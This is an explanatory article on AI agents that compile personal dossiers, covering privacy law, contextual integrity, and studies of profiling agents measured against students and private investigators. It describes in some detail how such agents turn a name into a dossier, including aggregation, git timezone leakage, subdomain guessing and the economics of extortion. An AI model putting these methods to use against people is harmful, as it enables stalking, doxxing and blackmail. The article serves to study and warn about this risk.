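# AI Agents That Compile Personal Dossiers for Harassment and Blackmail

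## What is a personal dossier, and what used to protect people from one?

A personal dossier is an account of one person's identity, contacts, places, history and weak points. Police officers, private detectives, journalists and spies have long written such files, but the work took skill and time that hardly anybody would spend on an ordinary person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) argue that the expense of investigating people protected their privacy online. They built an AI agent that writes dossiers from sources anyone can query, and they report that agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

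An agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that plans and carries out many steps using tools such as web search, a browser and code. The person who sets it up and runs it is its operator. Finding and connecting information from sources anyone can consult has long been called open-source intelligence, or OSINT. Computers have helped with OSINT for years, but mostly with single stages, such as copying web pages in bulk or filtering them by keyword. Language models can also write the search queries, pull people and places out of ordinary prose, combine information from several sources and draft the report, according to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026).

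A dossier can hurt its subject through doxxing or by serving as leverage. Doxxing is publishing someone's identifying or private details without consent, usually to harass or endanger them. Doxxers can often collect these details by legal and accessible means, according to *Doxxing Safety Pt I* (Barnett, 2026), a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Leverage is information used to pressure a person by threatening to reveal it or act on it. Unlike a doxxer, who wants an audience, a blackmailer wants to keep the information secret, at least for a while, because a threat to reveal it no longer works once everyone has read it.

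An invented example shows how a dossier differs from a single leaked fact. Marta has left a violent partner and moved to another city. Thieves steal a shop's customer list, which includes her new phone number. The leak could hurt her, but she can change the number. Suppose somebody then collects four things that nobody leaked. Her new employer, a bank, welcomes her to its local branch in a newsletter. A running club posts results from its Tuesday evening races that include her name. Her sister shares a birthday photo taken on Marta's balcony, with a church tower in the background. An old court notice records a debt. From these, that person can work out the streets she probably lives on, an hour each week when she is outdoors at a known place, a relative to approach, and something she might pay to keep from her employer. No page contained any of those conclusions, and she can't change them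 as she can a phone number.

Aggregation, or the mosaic effect, means combining facts that are harmless on their own into something revealing. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from academia. A student posts a screenshot of a conference acceptance email with the personal details masked and mentions that it is a first paper. Another post by the same student praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The conference publishes its list of accepted papers, with authors and affiliations. The city has only one university, so the list reveals the name that the student had masked in the screenshot.

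### Where the material comes from

The raw material is mostly dull, and much of it comes from people who meant no harm.

- Social media come first: posts, photos, job histories, and the friends who reply.
- Public registers hold more home addresses than most people realise. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reproduces chatbots' lists of American records that may contain one: property tax rolls, court filings, professional licences and, in some states, the voter roll.
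- Data brokers collect and sell personal data. The ones that run people-search sites, which sell look-ups by name, copy those registers, link each entry to a person and charge a few dollars or even cents.
- Breach data are personal records stolen from a company and circulated afterwards. They fit the definition of OSINT badly. A determined searcher may be able to get hold of them, but only because somebody committed a crime first.
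- Photographs give away places through their backgrounds and people through their faces. Facial-search services index pictures from across the web, as Paleka and colleagues note.
- Relatives, employers, universities and clubs publish things about a person who may never have posted a word.

The last of these exposes even careful people. A university has an ordinary reason to announce its scholarship winners, and the announcement contains nothing sensitive by itself. Chen and colleagues add that such publishers are usually unwilling to take down old pages, so the subject has no practical way to get them removed. One volunteer whom Paleka and colleagues profiled had not expected the agent to connect her with her father, since neither of them had written publicly about the relationship. Another did not think his home address was recorded anywhere on the internet, but the agent found it because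 his family's email domain encoded the street and house number.

### Practical obscurity

All this material was "public" long before agents existed, in the sense that no one was forbidden to look at it. People were protected by practical obscurity, which means that public facts were hard to find and combine.

The phrase entered U.S. law through the Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI kept criminal-history summaries, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a journalists' organisation, asked for one of them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The rap sheet was for a man whose family company had been described by a state crime commission as dominated by organised-crime figures. The Reporters Committee,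 which lost the case, later recounted that the litigation began in 1979 and lasted ten years.

The journalists argued that arrests and convictions are public events that courts record, so a man must have almost no interest in hiding a list of them. The justices called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". They saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search of courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerised summary in one place. They pointed out that the government had spent money compiling and indexing these files, which it would hardly have needed to do if the contents were already freely available. They also stated aggregation as a legal principle, writing that a compilation can affect privacy more than all its separate pieces do.

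The ruling governs what a federal agency must hand over. It did not stop a private person from collecting records from one courthouse after another, and it didn't need to, because doing so was so tedious. Tedium had become a weak protection well before AI agents arrived. Sherman compares two ways of finding a home address. The old way required knowing roughly where the person lived, visiting a government building, completing the request process and perhaps waiting. With a people-search site, a stalker anywhere in the country needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age.

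In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the same problem with a search engine. A Google search for a Spanish man's name brought up two newspaper pages from 1998 announcing a property auction to recover his social security debts, a matter long since settled. He complained to the Spanish data protection agency about both the newspaper and Google. The agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, because a ministry had ordered the notice published to attract bidders, but upheld his complaint against Google.

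The CJEU agreed that the search engine could be at fault where the publisher was not. A search on a name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of that person, built from information that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. The judges thought listing a page under someone's name could intrude on privacy more than the page itself did. So Google could have to remove the links even though the notice was true and lawfully published, and the man did not need to show that the links had harmed him. The judges left the Spanish court to check whether the public had some special reason to find the notice, as it might if he played a role in public life. The remedy removed the links only from searches for his name, and the notice could stay in the newspaper's archive, where people could still find it in other ways.

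A third line of thought, the mosaic theory, concerns the police. Anyone on the street may see a man walk into a clinic, but no passer-by sees every place he visits in a month. As Paleka and colleagues describe the theory, gathering such individually observable movements over a long period counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches by the American state. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter* (2018) that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's phone location records. The Court extended this to a much shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police hunting a robber had asked Google for the phones near a credit union around the time of the crime, and then for two hours of movements from a narrower group. An appeals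 panel found no search in two hours of data that the user had voluntarily exposed to Google, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Crocker and Lynch (2026), in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*, read the decision as covering even short-term tracking of someone's movements. That arguably goes beyond the mosaic theory, which depends on long-term aggregation.

These rulings restrain a federal agency, a search company and a police force, all large institutions where information collects. They don't stop Marta's former partner from compiling a dossier himself. The work involved used to hold him back, but an agent can do that work for him.

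### Why public facts can still do harm

The journalists' argument of 1989 hasn't gone away. If every item in a dossier was already public, what exactly has the compiler taken?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy by how information flows. Every setting has norms about who may share what with whom, and a flow breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. Chen and colleagues list the five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is passed on.

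Marta's sister is the sender of the birthday photo, their friends are the recipients, and Marta is the subject. The type of information is a family occasion, and the transmission principle is roughly that these people wish her well. When her former partner studies the church tower, the sender and subject are the same, but the recipient is a man she fled, the information is now a location, and the transmission principle no longer holds. On this theory, the fact that anyone could see the photo does little to determine whether his use of it is acceptable, because the photo's safety never depended on secrecy.

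The same idea fits how people describe the experience. Chen and colleagues analysed the 2,159 comments under a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students. Much of that information, such as names and schools, was often already public, but commenters still described feeling violated and helpless. They objected to a stranger using the information for a purpose nobody had in mind when publishing it. People who comment on a viral post select themselves, so the comments can't establish how common this reaction is.

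The American justices had come close to this view by citing a dictionary that defined private information as restricted to "a particular person or group or class of persons". They also relied on an earlier case about the Air Force Academy, which had pinned summaries of its disciplinary cases to 40 squadron notice boards, usually with the names removed. Although the summaries had been public within the Academy, the Court saw a privacy risk in releasing them outside it, because former colleagues might recognise a cadet from the remaining details.

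Contextual integrity can identify when a flow of information broke the norms of its setting, but that alone doesn't settle whether someone did wrong. Investigative reporting moves information out of its setting on purpose, often against the strong wishes of its subject, and much of it is worth having. It also matters who wanted the information and what for.

### Who wants a dossier

Stalkers and former partners want to know where their target is now. Sherman writes that abusers have used data brokers for decades to hunt people down, sometimes to kill them, and that the harm falls mostly on women. Sherman adds that people who intend to attack public servants have begun using the same sites. A harassment group also needs information about the target's employer and family, because its members may go after them too. An extortionist needs a secret and the names of the people the target is keeping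 it from.

States want to know who is connected to whom. The campaign group Privacy International concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can likely map relationships and pick out targets. The group words this cautiously because the agencies disclose almost nothing.

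Many people have good reasons to run the same searches. Journalists check who owns a company and whom its directors know. Due-diligence researchers look into a business partner before a client signs. Recruiters screen candidates, though whether the candidates see this as legitimate probably depends on how far the search goes. People also look themselves up as a precaution. Barnett similarly advises readers to reduce their digital footprint before anyone comes after them.

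Self-checking shows most clearly why nobody can build a search that serves only the second group. Chen and colleagues designed their agent as an auditing tool to let people see how exposed they are. It had to imitate a hostile stranger who starts from a full name and an affiliation, because an audit that misses what a stalker would find gives people false reassurance, which is worse than no audit. To check whether her former partner could trace her, Marta would start from her own name and employer, the same details he would use.

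Courts have mostly avoided judging the searcher's motives. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1989 that neither the identity of the person asking nor the purpose of the request mattered, so a correspondent with a serious story about organised crime was refused just as a stalker would have been. The Court based its decision on the fact that the file concerned a private citizen and revealed little about the government's own conduct. The CJEU likewise considered the role in public life of the person whose name is searched. Judges can apply these tests because they have the parties and the documents in front of them. An agent starts with a name and whatever its operator chooses to say about it, and it may have to do some of the searching before it can tell whether the name belongs to a public figure, such as a senator, or a private person like Marta.

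## How does an agent turn a name into a dossier?

Agents that compile dossiers work in rounds. In each round, the agent searches the web, keeps what seems to concern the right person, and uses what it has just found to choose its next searches. IcebergExplorer, Chen and colleagues' auditing tool, starts with a person's name and affiliation. These are its seed information, meaning what a searcher knows at the beginning.

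They express the agent's goal as a formula:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \, |\pi(K_0, S) \cap G|$$

$K_0$ is the seed information, and $S$ is all the public material on the web. $G$ is the full list of true facts about the person that someone could discover in that material, including unstated facts that a reader could infer. A strategy, $\pi$, is a way of choosing what to search for and read, and $\pi(K_0, S)$ is the record it produces. The symbol $\cap$ means the entries that appear in both that record and $G$, and the vertical bars mean the number of those entries. The best strategy, $\pi^*$, is therefore the one that collects the most true facts.

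The formula has no penalty for false facts, so a record with 90 true facts and 500 false ones would beat a record with 89 true facts and no false ones. Chen and colleagues write that a perfect audit would contain only true facts, and they built checks into the agent to keep errors out, so the agent's accuracy depends on how well those checks work. Nobody can calculate the score for a real person, because nobody has the full list $G$. In their tests, Chen and colleagues could only count the facts the agent found and have people check them one by one.

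### One round of the search

Suppose Marta's former partner gave such an agent her full name and the name of the bank where she works.

The language model first writes search queries based on the seed information, the record so far, its earlier queries, which it tries not to repeat, and notes from the previous round about what is missing. If the record shows that someone studied computer science, for instance, the notes might list GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, as a place to look. In the first round the agent has no notes and an empty record, so its queries about Marta would contain little more than her name and the bank's. The agent keeps the seed information in view during every later step so that the search doesn't drift towards somebody else.

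For each query, the search engine returns a list of web addresses with a short snippet of text from each. Reading every page would be slow and expensive, so the model first gives each snippet three scores. Relevance measures how strongly the snippet connects to the target. Novelty measures how much it would add to the record. Potential value is a guess at whether the address leads to a page with many well-organised facts, such as a staff profile. The agent adds up the scores and opens the page only if the total reaches a threshold.

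The newsletter that welcomed Marta to her branch would easily pass the first filter, but so could pages about a different person with the same name. Suppose a physiotherapist in another city shares Marta's first name and surname. Everything on her clinic's website is new to the record, so it scores well on novelty. Because the filter adds the two scores together, high novelty can make up for mediocre relevance.

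Next the agent downloads the chosen pages and cuts each one down to the passages about its target, along with any pictures and links, so that long documents fit within the amount of text a model can handle at once. The model then runs an identity check, which should filter out the physiotherapist. It compares the shortened text with the seed information and the record, and scores its confidence that the text is about the right person. The agent discards text that scores below a second threshold. If the text passes, the agent also queues the page's links for reading, so one correct page can lead to several more.

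A vision model examines the pictures from the pages that passed. It copies any legible text in the background, looks for clues to the location, and notes who else appears, since a photo together may confirm a relationship.

The agent now fits the new evidence into its record. It adds facts that the record lacks, updates facts when the evidence is more recent or more detailed, and deletes facts that the evidence refutes or shows to be out of date. An update might change "works at a bank" to "works at the bank's harbour branch". If the agent only added facts, the record would soon fill with duplicates and contradictions.

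At the end of the round, the model reviews the whole record. It notes the remaining gaps, which shape the next queries, and draws conclusions that depend on several sources. In the tests, the agent stopped after at most five rounds.

### Stated, inferred and assembled facts

Chen and colleagues sort what the agent finds into three tiers by how much work it takes to find. Marta can serve as an example for each tier.

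The first tier, called direct identifiable information, consists of facts stated outright in a source. Marta's job at the harbour branch, which appears in the newsletter, is one example. An ordinary search engine can find this, and the agent can use it to recognise other pages about her.

The second is contextually inferred information, which a single text implies without stating. Say the running club publishes a short interview with Marta, who jokes that she can hear every goal from her kitchen and that the number 9 tram is hopeless on match days. A careful reader will conclude that she lives close to the stadium and travels by tram. A keyword search for her address would miss the interview, since it contains no address.

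The third tier, aggregated mosaic information, comes from combining sources. The tram map shows one stop beside the stadium, and the bank's website lists the harbour branch's opening hours. Together with the newsletter and the interview, these suggest where Marta waits on weekday mornings and roughly when.

For one volunteer in the study, the agent went from the volunteer's homepage to a public social media account about hobbies. Many posts had location tags from cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city, weekend posts came from a second city, and restaurant reviews covered expensive places in both. From these, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute and the location of the family home, and estimated disposable income. The volunteer was deeply shocked and confirmed that all of it was correct.

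The tiers rank facts by how hard they are to find, not by how much harm they can do. A home address belongs to the first tier if a public register lists it. Still, when Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive each tier of discovery was in six everyday scenarios, such as dating and dealing with neighbours, the ratings rose with each tier. The participants came from academic mailing lists and networks, and more than two thirds were men, so their ratings may not match those of the people stalkers usually target.

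### How much it found, and how much was wrong

For the main test, Chen and colleagues picked 30 people at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference and got their consent. Two annotators then checked every web address and fact the agent found by hand, and they agreed on more than 95% of the items they both checked. For comparison, three doctoral students in computer science did the same task without the agent. The study calls them human experts, though they were not professional investigators.

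The table gives averages per person. The numbers of correct and incorrect facts follow from multiplying the number of facts by the accuracy.

| Who searched | Facts found | Accuracy | Correct | Incorrect | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 89 | 7 | 21 |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 80 | 21 | 14 |
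| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 Coder | 19 | 78% | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 15 | 0 | 18 |

The best run, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found almost six times as many correct facts as the students did and cost less than $3 per person. It took 21 minutes, while the students took 18. OpenAI's GPT-4o took five minutes and found fewer facts at about the same accuracy, but it refused to work on nine of the 30 people. GPT-4.1 reported the most facts, but so many were wrong that it had fewer correct ones than Gemini. Under the formula above, having fewer correct facts would count against GPT-4.1, but its 21 errors would not.

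A fact counted as accurate only if it was true and clearly connected to the target, so some of Gemini's seven errors may be true facts about somebody else. The dossier doesn't mark the errors, so anyone who wanted to rely on it would have to check all 96 facts, which takes time the agent was supposed to save. A harasser might skip that check, though a careful investigator wouldn't.

The search loop found far more facts but barely changed their accuracy. With its ordinary web search and reasoning, GPT-4o found about nine facts per person, also at 92% accuracy, compared with 70 inside the loop. Without web access, the chatbots produced only a few statements about each person, and nearly all were wrong, so the information must have come from the web pages and not from what the models had memorised.

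The 93% accuracy figure also depends on which facts are counted. The annotators split everything into the smallest pieces they could verify, so a researcher with many publications and prizes yields many facts. Gemini was right about 99% of such accomplishments, 83% of facts concerning location, 80% of contact details, and only 59% of what the study calls core identity (name, ethnicity, sex and age). The 60 people in the survey had rated the sensitivity of the same categories on a scale from 1 to 7, giving location 6.9, contact details 6.8 and accomplishments 3.1. The agent was therefore most accurate on the least sensitive facts. A stalker who wants an address should expect more errors than the 93% figure suggests, but an address that is right about four times out of five is still dangerous.

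Universities, publishers and conferences publish an unusual amount about academics, usually with an affiliation beside the name. Chen and colleagues chose academics partly for that reason, as a worst case. To test whether the results applied to other people, they ran the agent with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92% of them correct.

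GPT-4.1 surprisingly did better here than the 79% it achieved with the academics. The difference may come from who checked the facts. GPT-4.1 had scored worst on personal attributes, such as values and character traits, where the annotators accepted only 21% of its facts. People can confirm a description of their own character when an outsider can't, and they may also accept a vague or flattering one too readily. The second test still makes it hard to dismiss the first result as peculiar to academics, although 30 volunteers are too few to represent the public.

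The models were also several generations old by the end of 2026. Paleka and colleagues tested newer ones, and against professionals.

### Cleaning up the record

IcebergExplorer cleans up its record as it collects information. *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* describes a pipeline, built by Lin, Pi and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, that collects first and does most of the cleanup later. Its task was harder because it started with only a name and no affiliation. The pipeline ran on Qwen models, at least one of which is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision.

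In the first stage, one part of the system plans the searches and several others carry them out in parallel. The pipeline deliberately extracts too many possible facts at this point, because if it discarded apparent duplicates early it might lose real information. It stores the facts in a knowledge graph, a network in which the points are people, organisations and publications, and the lines between them are relations such as "works at" or "wrote a paper with". It then cleans up this graph with four operations:

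- Alias resolution merges points that probably stand for the same thing, such as a university's full name and its acronym.
- Type normalisation makes sure that each point has the right label, so that a conference doesn't appear as an employer.
- Relation deduplication merges several lines that make the same claim.
- Conflict arbitration chooses between values that disagree. Fixed rules favour a value that several independent sources support and that fits the rest of the graph. If the rules can't settle the matter, a language model decides. Weakly supported values keep a low-confidence label or drop out.

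In the second stage, the pipeline writes a report from the cleaned graph and checks each claim against the stored sources. A typical report was about 24 pages long.

Lin and colleagues tested the pipeline in February 2026 on ten consenting people, whom they describe in some places as members of their own team and in others as volunteers. They also ran a version without the graph clean-up, and had a human analyst do the same job with no time limit. They measured accuracy as the share of a report's claims that were correct, and coverage as the share of facts on a verified list that appeared in the report.

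| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Fields with contradictions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with clean-up | 81% | 73% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Pipeline without clean-up | 67% | 70% | 42% | 2 |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 0% | 4.2 |

At these rates, if a person had 100 facts on the verified list, the full pipeline would report 73 of them along with about 17 wrong claims. Without the clean-up, it would report 70 along with about 34 wrong claims, so the clean-up halves the errors but adds hardly any facts. The analyst would report 93 facts and about five wrong claims.

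The comparison is probably biased toward the analyst, because the verified list came from a manual search that the subjects then corrected, so facts that only the pipeline could have found were less likely to be on it. The study also excluded data brokers, leaked records and paywalled sources, which a malicious operator would have no reason to leave out.

The pipeline's 81% and IcebergExplorer's 93% aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different models, people and ways of counting. The lack of an affiliation may explain part of the gap, since a name alone often points to several people and adding a university usually narrows it to one.

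### Which person is this?

Entity resolution is computer scientists' term for deciding whether two records concern the same person. *LEAD* (2025), a paper on matching publications to their authors, notes that different individuals may share a name and that one individual may appear under several names. If an agent confuses the target with someone of the same name, it adds facts about a stranger to the dossier, and if it fails to connect the target's different names, it leaves out facts about the target.

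Stale records make both mistakes more likely. Suppose one page places Marta at an insurance office in her old city and another places her at the bank. She may have changed jobs, one of the pages may be wrong, or there may be two Martas. The pages could look the same in all three cases, but the agent should update the record in the first, delete a fact in the second, and discard one of the pages in the third. Dates would help, but old pages survive in archives and copies, and many are undated. Lin and colleagues ran into this problem with one person whose records pointed to several universities in the United States and Europe. Their pipeline left the conflict unresolved even after the clean-up.

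Context such as colleagues, employers and places usually distinguishes people with the same name, but namesakes may have those in common too. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, two language models from Anthropic judged whether pairs of author names belonged to the same person. They agreed with high confidence that seven pairs did. Six were one person under two spellings, but the seventh was two researchers surnamed Kim, with different given names, who worked in the same laboratory circles. Their shared co-authors had misled both models, so consulting a second model did not catch the error.

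A mistake of this kind can also lead to others. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how a language model's judgment changes as a profile grows. They used companies that had won public contracts in France, because official registration numbers show which records belong together. They showed a model between one and sixteen genuine records of a company, followed by a record of a different company with a similar name, and asked whether it belonged with the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of the other companies' records when it had seen one genuine record, and 24.5% when it had seen sixteen.

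The larger profile did help the model recognise records that belonged to the company, raising the share it accepted from 11% to 71%. But the six open-weight models, where Han and colleagues could measure this more finely, had become only slightly better at telling the company's records from a stranger's. Mostly they had become more likely to accept records of either kind. A likely explanation is that each additional record adds features that a stranger might happen to share, such as a city or a word in the name, while the features that set the stranger apart stay the same.

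They then replaced one of four genuine records with a record from the wrong company. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the San Diego pipeline, accepted 33% of that company's other records when all four were genuine and 65% after the replacement. Telling the models to look for signs of a different company didn't solve the problem, and it made Qwen3-32B worse. A stricter acceptance threshold helped, but choosing the right one requires a set of examples with known answers, which someone looking for one person is unlikely to have.

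These percentages are for companies and can't be assumed to hold for people, but the mechanism fits how dossier agents work. IcebergExplorer compares each new page with the seed information and everything it has already accepted. If the physiotherapist's website passed the identity check, her clinic and city would become part of Marta's record, and the next page about the physiotherapist would look more like a match. The seed information should limit this effect because it stays in every comparison.

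How much this matters depends on the name. Han and colleagues found no such loosening among Czech and Bulgarian companies, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. An unusual username can be enough to identify a person. Chen and colleagues contrast a distinctive handle, which an agent can follow from one site to the next, with a name like John Smith, which takes a lot of work to link to the right person. People with common names still have some practical obscurity, but they are also more likely to be mistaken for somebody else. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes an agent that searches for bad press about people for anti-money-laundering checks, and lists common names as a persistent difficulty. If such an agent merges two people with the same name, it can attribute one person's criminal record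 to the other.

Some tools check for ambiguous names before they start. *mimeo* (2026) presents a program that collects the public work of well-known experts. It first runs a quick search to check whether a name could refer to more than one notable person, and if so, it either asks the user to choose or stops. The San Diego pipeline had no such step in its tests, where nobody could correct it during a run. Marta's former partner could tell at a glance which person is Marta, because he knows her face, her age and her family. Someone running an agent on thousands of strangers couldn't, so mistaken identity is a bigger obstacle to bulk profiling than to tracking down one person the operator knows.

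## How do agents compare with professional investigators?

The doctoral students whom IcebergExplorer outperformed had no training in finding people, so that result is weak evidence of how agents compare with private detectives. An older experiment did use experts, but for a smaller task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) had language models look up volunteers on the web and write each of them a phishing email, a message designed to trick the reader into clicking a link. Of the people who received the fully automated emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. The research behind the emails was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers. But a dossier needs far more information than a convincing email, which needs only a detail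 or two, such as someone's current project.

Paleka and colleagues gave their agent the larger job. Some of the team had previously used agents to put real names to pseudonymous accounts, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026). The new agent starts with a name and enough extra detail to rule out namesakes. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, that it searches social media, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that look people up in past leaks. It had no access to closed government or company systems. "Sources that anyone can query" therefore includes some that charge a fee and some that use breach data. The San Diego study's rules excluded both, so this test is closer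 to what a malicious operator would do.

### The contest

The team hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, on topics such as their relatives, their love lives and where they lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services.

After about four hours on a case, the professional investigators had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it reached 78%, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

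There were about 12.6 questions per volunteer, which is enough to work out the price of a correct answer.

| Who searched | Score | Cost per person | Correct answers per person | Cost per correct answer | Cost for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 55% | $284 | 6.9 | $41 | $284,000 |
| Agent, small budget | 55% | $16 | 6.9 | $2.30 | $16,000 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 | 9.8 | $7.10 | $70,000 |

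At an investigator's hourly rate, $16 buys 13 minutes of work and $70 buys just under an hour.

Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 produced roughly three more correct answers per person, at about $19 each, or eight times the price of the earlier ones. That is still less than half the average cost of the investigators' answers. The higher budget would suit an operator fixated on one person more than one who wants a rough picture of many people.

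Even at the higher budget, the agent failed to answer 22% of the questions correctly. It matters a good deal to the person under investigation whether the agent gives no answer or a confident wrong one.

### Was it a fair fight?

The comparison covered only seven volunteers, so the 23-point gap in scores could be a good deal smaller or larger with seven others. If the 88 questions were independent of each other, the margin of error from chance alone would be about ten percentage points either way for the investigators' score and about nine for the agent's. The real margins are probably wider, because questions about the same person tend to be easy or hard together. Someone who has never used social media, for example, will be difficult on nearly every question, and each volunteer accounts for about a seventh of the total.

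The cost difference is harder to dismiss. Even if the agent had needed four times as much money to match the investigators, it would have spent $64, less than a quarter of what they cost.

The rules also excluded much of what detectives are good at. Antipov reports that the investigators couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use certain offline sources. A neighbour, for example, can often say who lives in a flat, but a search engine can't find what the neighbour knows. The contest therefore measured desk research, the part of the work that suits an agent best, and doesn't show that agents can replace investigators. But stalkers and harassment groups mostly do desk research, so the contest is a reasonable guide to how much of that work an agent can now do for them.

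The agent's score rose when it had more money to spend, and the investigators' scores would presumably have risen if they had been given more than four hours. Four hours may be a normal budget for a cheap background check, but it isn't the most a professional can do. A better experiment would plot both scores against spending, up to several days of human work. The point where the investigators' curve flattens out would show whether more time would have let them answer the 15 questions that only the agent answered.

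The investigators were allowed to use AI, which worked in their favour. The study therefore compared professionals using ordinary AI tools with an agent built for the purpose, and the professionals still cost more. Investigators who adopt such agents will close this gap, and their fees will then mostly pay for judgment and legwork.

The volunteers, who all consented after an ethics review, may not resemble the people stalkers look for. One of the agent's methods was reading clues in programmers' work, which suggests that at least some volunteers wrote software. Programmers leave technical traces that a bus driver doesn't, which would make the agent look better than it is. On the other hand, people with something serious to hide are less likely to volunteer, so the secrets the agent found may be milder than those in the general population.

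### What cheap investigation changes

For a person with one target, the saving is small. Marta's former partner could probably have afforded $284. But he may not have wanted to talk to a professional who might ask why he was looking for her, turn him down, or remember him if the police asked. Using an agent removes the need to involve another person, as well as the fee.

The $16 is also only a running cost. It excludes the work of building the agent, and the team did not release its implementation because of the risk of misuse. If a copy cost $50,000 to build, it would pay for itself after about 190 investigations, since each one saves $268 compared with hiring a professional. The $50,000 is a guess, and coding agents are lowering the cost of building a copy, but the example shows why an agent makes more financial sense for someone who wants to investigate many people.

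Extortion is an example. Say an extortionist spends $c$ on investigating each target, a fraction $q$ of the targets pay up, and each payment is worth $v$. Leaving aside other costs and the risk of prison, the scheme makes money when

$$q \times v > c$$

If each payment is worth $1,000, an extortionist who pays investigators $284 per target needs more than 28% of targets to pay to make a profit. With agents at $16 per target, the break-even rate is 1.6%, or about one in sixty. Few ordinary people were worth investigating at $284, but at $16 an extortionist can investigate everyone on a list to find out who has a secret.

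Full dossiers cost more than answers to a dozen questions, at about $100 each, or $100,000 for 1,000. The volunteers who read their own dossiers gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to do the same work. At $72 an hour, that is $2,160 per dossier, or $2.16 million for 1,000. Compiling all 1,000 would take one investigator 15 years, working full time.

The 30-hour estimate is less reliable than the contest figures. The volunteers were guessing right after reading an impressive result, and most of them had presumably never done this kind of job. According to Antipov, 12% doubted that a specialist could compile such a detailed dossier at all. Still, their estimate makes the agent about 22 times cheaper, close to the 18 times measured in the contest.

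Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, governments and others gain unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. At $100 each, dossiers on a million people would cost $100 million, which many states could afford but no harassment group could. A state could also start with the $16 version and order full dossiers only on the people who interest it.

### What the volunteers read about themselves

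The agent compiled dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and 89 of them read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. A typical dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs. These readers rated their dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average.

The median reader marked 11 findings as surprising. About 80% found at least one that startled them, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Antipov instead describes the same 80% as people who found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to dig up. And 27% believed the contents could do serious harm.

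If that 27% held for other people, a buyer of 1,000 dossiers would get about 270 containing something seriously damaging, at roughly $370 apiece. Each would cost about $8,000 to produce by hand. However, the subjects themselves judged what was seriously damaging, and about 51 people never finished the review. Those who finished may have had the most interesting dossiers.

The agent inferred that one volunteer had been unfaithful. It worked out when the volunteer's relationship with their current partner had probably begun and, separately, how long their relationship with a former partner had lasted, and found that the two overlapped. The volunteer confirmed this, saying it revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". Probably no source mentioned an affair. To keep it hidden, the volunteer would have had to notice that two sets of unremarkable dates, possibly published by different people,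 revealed it when combined.

Other findings were about relatives. One volunteer's father had disappeared without a trace from the family home years before, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. Another dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. Such facts could easily serve as leverage, and the volunteers could have done little to keep them off the web because they were about someone else.

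The agent also reconstructed people's travels and linked anonymous profiles to their owners. Some of its methods went beyond web search. Git, the program most software developers use to track changes to their code, records the local time of each change and its offset from universal time. Developers who publish their code therefore also publish the time zone they were in on each working day, and a run of changes from a different zone suggests a trip or a move. The agent also guessed at subdomains, the names that can stand in front of a web address, to find parts of a site that no search had turned up. A human investigator could do either of these things, but few would think to try them on an ordinary person or consider them worth billing for.

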